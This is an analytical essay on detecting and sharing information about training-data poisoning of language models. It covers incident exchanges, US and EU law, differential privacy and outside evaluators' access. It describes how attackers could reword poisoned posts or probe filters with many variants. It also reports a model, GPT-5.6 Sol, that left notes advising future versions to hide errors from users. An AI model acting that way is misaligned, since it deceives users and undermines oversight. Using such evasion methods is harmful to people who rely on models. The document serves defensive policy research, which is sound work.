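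An ISAC might be particularly good at dealing with poisoned samples. The pharmacy firm could send members the addresses of the 300 posts, the names of the 12 accounts and a hash of each post. Members with provenance records could search for these in minutes without showing anyone their training data, and the firm wouldn't have to reveal its filtering rules. The hashes would match only exact copies, so members would need the addresses and account names to find posts that the attacker had reworded.

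A warning is much more useful to another company before its training run than after it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that an exchange prioritize timely, usable warnings over complete reports. A regulator who needs to establish responsibility needs completeness more than speed, and may take months. One report is unlikely to serve both purposes well, so a company might send a short warning to the ISAC on the first day and a full report to the regulator later.

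Someone could also abuse an exchange by falsely reporting a critic's website or a competitor's product reviews as poisoned, so that every member removes them from its training data. Members should therefore inspect the data named in a warning before deciding whether to delete it. They would also have to keep the warnings private, since an attacker who learned which posts had been caught could write ones that are harder to detect.

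### How experts ranked information sharing

*AI Security Priorities* ranks information and incident sharing second in importance among its priorities. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, and RAND, a US research organisation, led the work. They interviewed 5 of 30 invited experts, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance. Another seven experts estimated the effort each would take.

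The researchers merged three proposals into the information-sharing priority, which ranked second because of a proposal for governments to share threat intelligence with AI companies. That would help developers, but the information would travel in the opposite direction to an incident report. Creating an ISAC or something similar ranked seventh.

The scoring also exaggerates small differences. Experts rated each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top rating counts as much as ten of the next highest. The ISAC proposal's average was 37.89. This average and the published standard deviation fit nine ratings, with three at 100, four at 10, one at 1 and one at 0. If one of the four experts who gave it 10 had given it 100, the average would have risen to 47.89 and the proposal would have come first out of 68 projects. The results show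 that several experts consider information sharing very important, but not whether it ranks above or below the other leading proposals.

The cost-effectiveness scores are somewhat more informative, and divide each project's importance by its estimated effort and by one plus the number of existing efforts. Recommendations on how to report AI security incidents scored 0.59, while an ISAC scored 0.08. Their importance scores were fairly close, so the ISAC scored lower mostly because it would take more effort, more work on it already exists, or both. This suggests that agreeing on what to report is the better place to start. However, the researchers could count only public efforts, so they may have missed private exchanges between companies.

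Gekker and colleagues disclose substantial conflicts of interest. Three of them work at Irregular, including two co-founders who own shares in it. Irregular helped design the study and sells services that match several of the recommendations, including security testing and audits. Another author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave the full disclosure to independent reviewers, who checked for bias. The disclosure does not list information sharing among the recommendations likely to benefit Irregular, so the conflict matters less here than for audits. The study's recruitment of experts through professional networks is probably a bigger concern, because people who work in AI security are likely to favour more coordination within their field.

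### Legal protection for sharing

A company's lawyers may object to sharing details of an incident even if its security team wants to. For example, a pharmacy firm's warning about an attack could become evidence in a patient's lawsuit, and the firm's contract with a data supplier might forbid it from discussing the data. Competition law is another obstacle, because if several large developers agree to stop buying from a supplier whose dataset contained poison, the supplier could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

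In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of these risks. It lets companies voluntarily share information about threats with the government and with one another, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists the main protections: limits on liability for sharing, exemption from public records requests, and no loss of legal privilege over what companies share. The act also contains an exemption from competition law.

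The protections are temporary. They expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress restored them that November until 30 January 2026. According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, President Trump signed another extension on 3 February, which covered the gap retroactively and ran to the end of September. Congress has since extended them to 11 December 2026.

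As of early November 2026, nobody knew what would happen after that. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate has not begun to debate its own version, because a vote to start failed in July. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that a long-term renewal also faces an obstacle in Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and insists that it include a provision on speech. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries are lobbying for the House's extension.

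When the act lapsed in autumn 2025, companies kept sharing information but had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *Update CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). Companies with established partners and routines can probably manage a few weeks without the act's protection. A new AI ISAC would have more trouble, because it would be asking companies to share a kind of information they have never shared before, under a law that could expire within weeks.

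It is also unclear how far the act covers poisoning. The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". If an attacker breaks into a company's storage and alters its training files, the attacker's network addresses are clearly indicators. Forum posts that contain false medical claims are less clearly so, since publishing them doesn't involve a break-in. Defining AI in the act wouldn't necessarily settle this, but Congress could do so by stating that information about deliberately corrupted training data counts as an indicator.

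### Safe harbours and aviation

A safe harbour is a legal or contractual promise that people who report or research in good faith will not be penalised for it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend one for outsiders who test AI models. Gekker and colleagues suggest exploring safe harbours for companies that share security information. A law that protects a company when it reports a backdoor would not protect a researcher who finds the same backdoor without permission.

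A safe harbour shouldn't remove a company's responsibility for the harm itself. If the pharmacy firm could avoid all liability by filing a report, the two patients would lose their claims, and the firm would have less reason to check its data. A narrower safe harbour would prevent courts and regulators from using the report as evidence but still allow the same facts to be proved in other ways. Companies would find this less attractive, but reporting would at least leave them no worse off than staying silent.

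Aviation is the best-known example of such an arrangement. Pustozerova and colleagues cite EU Regulation 376/2014, which combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of identifying details and a "just culture", meaning that people aren't punished for honest mistakes. They conclude that regulators can require reports and still treat the people who file them leniently. In the US, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's staff can contact a pilot with questions before they remove the name. An AI exchange could do the same, but only if reports weren't fully anonymous when submitted.

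Other features of aviation reporting are harder to copy. Pilots usually report their own mistakes, but an engineer who reports poisoned data is disclosing an employer's secrets and may be breaking a contract. Anonymity is also easier to protect among thousands of pilots than among the handful of companies that train the largest language models. A report that mentioned the size of the training corpus and the month of the model's release could identify the company without naming it. Aviation regulators also have decades of experience deciding what counts as a near miss.

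The comparison does support separating the organisation that collects reports from the one that imposes penalties. Under the EU and state laws, reports go to public authorities, most of which also enforce the rules or work closely with authorities that do. Companies will probably report little beyond what the law requires. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning, because concerns about exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting there.

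### Leaks from the reports themselves

An incident report can help an attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone attacks a company mainly to force it to disclose confidential information in a report. For example, a competitor could plant obviously poisoned data on a forum, then learn from the report that the company trains on that forum. This works better when regulators demand and publish more detail.

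Even if an exchange publishes only totals, they can reveal which company reported an incident. Suppose the exchange publishes the number of reports in a category only if there are at least five. A competitor could file four fake reports on the poisoning of pharmacy chatbots. If the category then appears, the competitor knows that at least one other company has reported a case. If only one company sells pharmacy chatbots, the competitor can identify it. Checking who files reports would make this harder, but members could still combine the published figures with their own real reports.

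Pustozerova and colleagues recommend standard categories instead of free text, with enough reports in each that no company stands out. For poisoning, it is hard to make categories both broad enough to protect companies and specific enough to be informative. A category for all attacks on AI systems would be large enough to hide individual companies but useless for estimating how common poisoning is. A category for backdoors in healthcare language models would be informative but might contain a single case.

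### Adding noise to small counts

Differential privacy is a way to publish totals while limiting what anyone can learn about a single incident. The publisher adds enough random noise to the true count that adding or removing one incident changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7.

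Simple counts usually get Laplace noise, which is equally likely to be positive or negative and becomes exponentially less likely as it gets larger. Its standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1. The chance that the noise exceeds some size *t* in either direction is e^(−ε*t*), so when ε = 1, about 95% of results are within 3 of the true count.

That is far too much noise for a category with two incidents. The published figure would usually fall between −1 and 5, with a 7% chance of being zero or less, which would suggest that no poisoning had occurred. A category with no incidents would have the same 7% chance of showing two or more. Researchers couldn't tell whether a year-on-year rise from two to four was real.

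A larger ε reduces both the noise and the privacy. With ε = 5, the standard deviation falls to 0.28 and a count of two would round to the right number 92% of the time. But a single incident could change the probability of a result by a factor of 148, leaving hardly any protection.

Hiding whether a company filed any reports takes more noise than hiding a single incident. If one company may have filed up to five of the reports, the noise has to be five times as large, which at ε = 1 means a standard deviation of about 7.

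The method works much better for large counts because the noise doesn't grow with the count. If companies reported 400 near misses in a year, noise with ε = 1 would usually change the total by less than 1%. Even if regulators added enough noise to protect companies that each filed up to five reports, 95% of results would be within 15 of the true number. For the few serious incidents, regulators would do better to let a small number of vetted people read the full reports than to publish a noisy count.

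## Giving researchers access to training data and models

Even a complete set of incident reports would cover only the attacks that somebody had noticed, so researchers need to examine training data and models to find the rest. A few developers publish both. Others keep them private but run studies with a public institute, let outsiders search the data on the developers' computers, or invite evaluators to work in their offices. Regulators can also use their legal powers to inspect models.

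| Arrangement | What the researcher sees | Who decides | What may be published | What it can answer about poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Corpus, weights and code | The developer, once for everybody | Anything | Whether known poison reached training, and what it did to that model |
| Joint study | Whatever the partners agree on | Developer and institute | Results that both accept | How well an attack or defence works in chosen conditions |
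| Remote search of private data | Search results without the documents | Usually the developer, sometimes a court | Results that pass a disclosure check | Whether known poison is in the corpus |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, staff and some training data | The developer | Conclusions, with redactions | Potentially any question, if the agreement covers it |
| Regulator's inspection | Documents and model access that the regulator demands | The regulator | Very little | Whether the developer checks its data as it claims |

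### Open models and joint studies

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models. Its OLMoTrace tool finds passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. If an OLMo model repeats a false claim about a medicine, anyone can look for training documents that contain the claim. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the claim from that document, but it gives outside investigators a starting point that they don't have with a commercial chatbot.

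Open models are probably less attractive targets because fewer people use them, so finding no poison in an open corpus is weak evidence that commercial corpora are free of it. Finding poison would be more informative, because many developers collect the same public web pages and other developers have probably collected the poisoned page as well.

Published training datasets are sometimes withdrawn. In 2023, the hosts of Books3, a collection of pirated books in The Pile, took it offline after a complaint from an anti-piracy group. That December, the maintainers of LAION-5B, a list of billions of captioned images, withdrew it because Stanford researchers had found links to child abuse images. They later released a cleaned version. Researchers repeating an older poisoning study may therefore have to use different data.

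The 250-document experiment is the best-known joint study of poisoning. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could agree on it fairly easily because it used models trained for the experiment, so nobody had to share a commercial training corpus.

Public institutes also test commercial models before release, but usually with much less access. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists US and British government testers among those that OpenAI used. The longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. At most, testers could query the model through an interface, in some cases with the safety filters off or using a version without safety training. This access is reasonable for measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but a tester is unlikely to guess an unknown trigger in three weeks of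 queries.

A joint study would also be a good way to run the test with harmless marked documents suggested earlier. If the institute added 10,000 of them without telling the filtering team which ones, and they passed the filters at the 0.13% rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for an open pipeline, about 13 would reach training. The 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.07% to 0.22%, narrow enough to show whether the developer's filters are ten times better or worse than the open ones.

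### Searching data without taking it away

A developer or an independent operator could let researchers analyse training data without seeing it, as medical researchers already do with English health records through a system called OpenSAFELY. The researchers write a program and test it on made-up patient records. The program then runs on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. Such a service is one form of secure research environment, a system in which approved researchers analyse data that they cannot take away.

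Outsiders have already searched a commercial training corpus in a somewhat similar way, though for a lawsuit. In 2024, OpenAI gave experts for the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* two virtual machines to search its training data for the newspapers' articles. In a court filing that November, the newspapers' lawyers said they had spent over 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased their work on one of the machines. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever was at fault, the episode shows that such searches are technically possible, and that it's risky to let the company under investigation run the computers.

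An exact search misses copies in which an attacker has changed a word. A program can find these by breaking each document into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and looking for matches. A 250-word post has 243 of these sequences. Changing one word in the middle alters eight of them and leaves 235 (97%) intact, so the program still finds the copy. But changing every eighth word alters every sequence. To find thorough rewrites, the program would have to compare meanings, which would take more computing and produce more false matches.

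The researcher may also want to hide the search from the developer, for instance because a victim shared the poisoned document in confidence. Confidential computing uses special processors to hide a program and its data from the computer's owner while the program runs. It came fourth in the importance ranking by Gekker and colleagues, whose description covers protecting model weights, code and data. These processors could also run a search without showing the corpus to the researcher or the query to the developer.

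Even yes-or-no answers about whether a document is in the training data can help an attacker. Someone could post 100 versions of a false claim, ask which ones a laboratory had kept, and learn which style gets past its filters. The operator should therefore accept only documents whose origin the researcher can explain, and watch for long series of similar requests. Both precautions are harder if the operator can't see the queries.

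### What happened after the September 2026 pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access to its systems. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both companies have since given evaluators access, on rather different terms.

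Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Excluding customer data could matter for research on poisoning, because Anthropic trains on conversations from users who agree to it. It is unclear whether those conversations still count as customer data once they are in a training set. If they do, METR can't check whether someone has poisoned Claude through them.

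Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with an agreement with four organisations, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI as saying that they may receive saved versions of models, source code, and training and evaluation data, "based on what each evaluation needs".

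Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. OpenAI can also withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it would make the company look bad. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

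In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and its choice of evaluators but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. This seems right, since employees don't normally need an agreed list of claims before they can look at something.

None of the projects announced at either company is about outsiders poisoning training data. Apollo's comes closest, because Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mentions the risk that a misaligned model might try to poison its successor, which a test of the finished model alone could miss. UA.News reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors from users, which hints at how such poisoning might begin. If a developer trained the next model on such notes, the attacker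 would be the earlier model instead of an outsider.

METR's earlier work shows how much redaction can depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks of AI agents inside four companies. In it, METR stated that, with exceptions it marked, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. Its next major study at Anthropic examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the study took 11 weeks and included staff interviews and data on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

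That study was separate from the September pledge, and its subject, research speed, is unusually sensitive. A count of poisoned documents would reveal much less to competitors, so findings on poisoning might be redacted less, though an explanation of how the documents got past the filters would probably still be removed.

### What regulators can inspect

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can demand a developer's technical documentation and other information it needs to check compliance. The act's Annex XI requires this documentation to cover where the training data came from and how the developer cleaned and filtered it. These are some of the facts about pipelines that researchers who study poisoning most need.

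If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through a query interface or other technical means. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 doesn't expressly mention the training corpus, so a developer might argue that the Commission can ask how it filtered its data but can't search the data itself. The act is clearer about high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Article 74 gives national authorities access to the training, validation and testing datasets where they need it, including remotely where appropriate. However, the main requirements for these systems don't apply yet.

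Regulators also have to keep trade secrets confidential. If the Commission found poisoned data in a corpus, it could make the developer fix the problem, but researchers might learn only that an investigation had taken place. The powers were less than four months old in late November 2026, so there was very little experience to judge them by.

Other rules require developers to bring in evaluators themselves. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), signatories of the EU's code of practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. An Illinois law will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to commission outside audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. Because these audits assess compliance, auditors might look for poisoning only if the developer's own safety rules mention it.

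### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, and very large search engines to give researchers private data. Researchers apply to the national regulator, called the digital services coordinator, in the country where the platform has its EU base. For many platforms this is Ireland.

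The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the study's funding and can keep the data secure. The study must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge. The coordinator has up to 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.

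The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative. The coordinator decides within another 15 days, and can require the researcher to use a secure environment.

The act has applied in full since February 2024, but vetted access started late because it depended on detailed rules that took effect only on 29 October 2025. Several countries were also late to appoint or empower a coordinator, and in May 2025 the Commission decided to take five of them to court. A coordinator could have taken until late February 2026 to process an application filed on the first possible day, so few finished studies can exist yet.

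The clearest results so far come from a simpler part of Article 40, which covers data already public on a platform. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data. Platforms therefore have a financial reason to comply, but the first fine came more than two years after their duties began.

The most useful feature for AI is that a regulator, rather than the company, chooses the researchers. Other parts would transfer badly to training data:

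- Platform researchers mostly study things that are common enough to show up in a sample or a total. Poison may be one document in 620,000, so its study needs a search of everything.
- A platform's posts come with accounts and dates attached. A training corpus is mostly copied from other people's websites, often without such details, and much of it is under copyright.
- Platforms need their posts to run the service. A developer can delete a corpus once training ends and the model will still work, so a right of access is worth little without a duty to keep the data.

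The act's wording is also a problem, because a training corpus isn't data about how a platform affects its users, and many developers don't run a very large platform. Researchers would probably need a new law rather than a generous reading of this one.

### One poisoned post in two searches

Suppose the pharmacy firm from the earlier example gives one of the false forum posts to a university researcher, who wants to know whether a large laboratory trained a model on it. The numbers in this example are invented.

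To search remotely, she would submit the post and a program that looks for exact copies of it and for texts that share at least half of its eight-word sequences. The program would search both the data as the laboratory collected it and the version that entered training, and would return four numbers.

| | As collected | As used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 14 | 2 |
| Close copies | 61 | 9 |

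She would learn that the post reached training and that the filters removed most copies. If both columns showed zero, the laboratory probably never collected the post, unless somebody had reworded it heavily. If only the second column showed zero, the filters removed every copy. A search of only the final data would return zero in both cases.

She couldn't tell from these numbers what the copies were or whether the model had learned the false claim. Some of the nine close copies might be replies that quoted the post to warn other readers. And if the operator used the usual rule for medical statistics, which hides small counts to protect patients, it would delete the two most interesting numbers in the table, the 2 and the 9.

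An embedded evaluator could read all 11 documents and find, say, that five were warnings. The evaluator could then ask the engineers why the filter had passed the other six, and look for more posts from the same accounts. With the laboratory's help, the evaluator could resume training from a saved version of the model, once with the six posts and once without, and ask both resulting models about the two medicines. Comparing their answers would give much better evidence of harm than any search.

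The researcher herself wouldn't be there, though. She would have to persuade an organisation such as METR or Apollo to investigate her question, and the laboratory could object that it was outside the agreed scope. Even if the investigation went ahead, she might read only that a small number of known poisoned documents had reached training, with the experiment redacted. The evaluator might answer a better question than the narrow one the remote search would answer, but she couldn't verify the result.

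### Objections to opening data and models

Training corpora contain personal data and copyrighted text, so publishing one could break the law in several countries. This is a strong argument against publication but a weaker one against remote searches, which return only counts. In the EU, research organisations may also copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, and keep the copies securely to verify their results. A university could therefore hold a corpus for research even where it couldn't publish it. Developers may worry more about lawsuits, since a search that can find a poisoned page can also show that the corpus contains a copyrighted novel. An operator could limit this risk by accepting only searches for suspected poison.

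Developers also say that details of their training are valuable to competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company can't share publicly. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's study of research speed, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

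It is reasonable for a developer to keep a filter's exact rules secret, but harder to justify withholding the share of marked documents that get through. Developers alone currently decide what to keep secret. The procedure for platform data is better because a company can object to a request, but a regulator makes the decision.

Each outside organisation with access also gives attackers another place to steal from. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and that someone had later systematically probed its public systems. It believes that nobody reached sensitive information. Anthropic's use of company hardware and OpenAI's on-site environment reduce this risk because the data never has to leave the developer, but they also make evaluators more dependent on the company they are evaluating.

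The worry that developers will choose friendly researchers is the hardest to answer. Anthropic and OpenAI both pick their own evaluators, who may want to be invited back. Some evidence suggests that these evaluators can still be critical. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access. But this is one case, and we can't tell from it how many critical researchers the companies never invited.

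Both companies let evaluators disclose at least some of the limits on their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement. Readers can then discount a report whose evaluators saw very little, though they still can't know what the evaluators would have found with more access. A regulator or an independent fund could go further by assigning evaluators from an approved list. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators a principle of future US legislation, which would at least stop companies from ending the arrangement at will.

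### Protecting people who test without permission

Many researchers will never be invited to inspect a developer's training data or models, but they can still look for signs of poisoning from outside. Bommasani and colleagues want a safe harbour for researchers who do this kind of testing. They also list how developers acquire data as one of the areas the public knows too little about.

A useful safe harbour has to protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. Somebody who sends a chatbot 100,000 unusual phrases in search of a trigger may break its terms of use, and the company can close the account. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but a company can still sue or block a researcher. A company should therefore promise not to sue testers and to keep its automated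 abuse systems from blocking them.

Experiments on training itself are harder to protect. A researcher could put a harmless invented fact on a few hundred web pages, wait a year, and see which chatbots know it without searching the web. This would measure exposure in real commercial pipelines, which no laboratory experiment has done. But the pages would reach every company's crawler, so a promise from one developer wouldn't be enough. Developers also couldn't give permission to post on other people's websites. A fair rule might cover only harmless text on pages that the researcher owns, and require the researcher to file a record of the pages in advance with a trusted third party. The record would also help to distinguish the experiment from an attack.

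A safe harbour mainly widens the range of people who examine models, which partly offsets developers' power to choose their evaluators. It doesn't give anyone access to training data or weights.

### Whether researchers use shared data

Better access would achieve less if researchers didn't share what they found or use what others shared. The best evidence on sharing comes from computer security in general. For *Data to Infinity and Beyond*, Crowder, Lu and colleagues at the University of Florida reviewed 3,840 papers from seven conferences between 2019 and 2023 and found 948 whose main contributions included a new dataset. In 60% of these papers, the authors didn't say whether the data was available. The team could get at least part of the data for only 265 (28%).

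Of the 189 papers on security and internet measurement with supposedly public datasets, 20 provided no usable data. Eleven of these linked to a repository or website that didn't contain the data, and most of the others had broken or restricted links. Three more datasets disappeared during the study. Of the datasets the team could open, 16% were impossible to understand even with the paper at hand.

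Crowder and colleagues checked reuse for the 92 accessible datasets whose papers had at least 20 citations. Nobody had reused 41% of them, and the rest had a median of two reuses. The overall share never reused is probably higher, because the other 173 datasets came from less-cited papers. If nobody reused any of those, it would be about 80%.

The size of a dataset and its number of files made no detectable difference to how often it was reused, but the type of data apparently did. Other researchers had reused each of the nine internet traffic datasets at most once, perhaps because the internet changes so fast that people prefer to collect fresh data. Tranco, a simple and regularly updated list of the million most visited domains, was the most popular dataset, with 499 reuses. The second most popular, on 5G mobile networks, had 42. That data is hard to collect, so researchers had a good reason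 to reuse it.

These results may not apply exactly to poisoning. The team left out datasets that researchers had made only to test their own tool, which probably excludes many collections of poisoned samples. It also didn't ask authors for data that was available on request. Still, samples of real poison would be hard to get, like the 5G data, and would go out of date, like internet traffic. A one-time release of poisoned documents might therefore be used a few times and then forgotten. A short list of suspicious domains, hashes and dates, updated every month, would be easier to maintain and more likely to be used.

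Conferences could help by checking data as well as code. Their review committees award badges for working software, but as Crowder and colleagues point out, they don't assess the quality of datasets. The team recommends that authors explain every file and column, say whether they will maintain the data, and provide a small sample when the full dataset is too large to open easily. Authors who share poisoned data should also document how each sample was found and which filters it had already passed. Otherwise, other researchers can't tell whether a filter that catches every sample is effective, because the dataset might contain only poison that similar filters had already caught.
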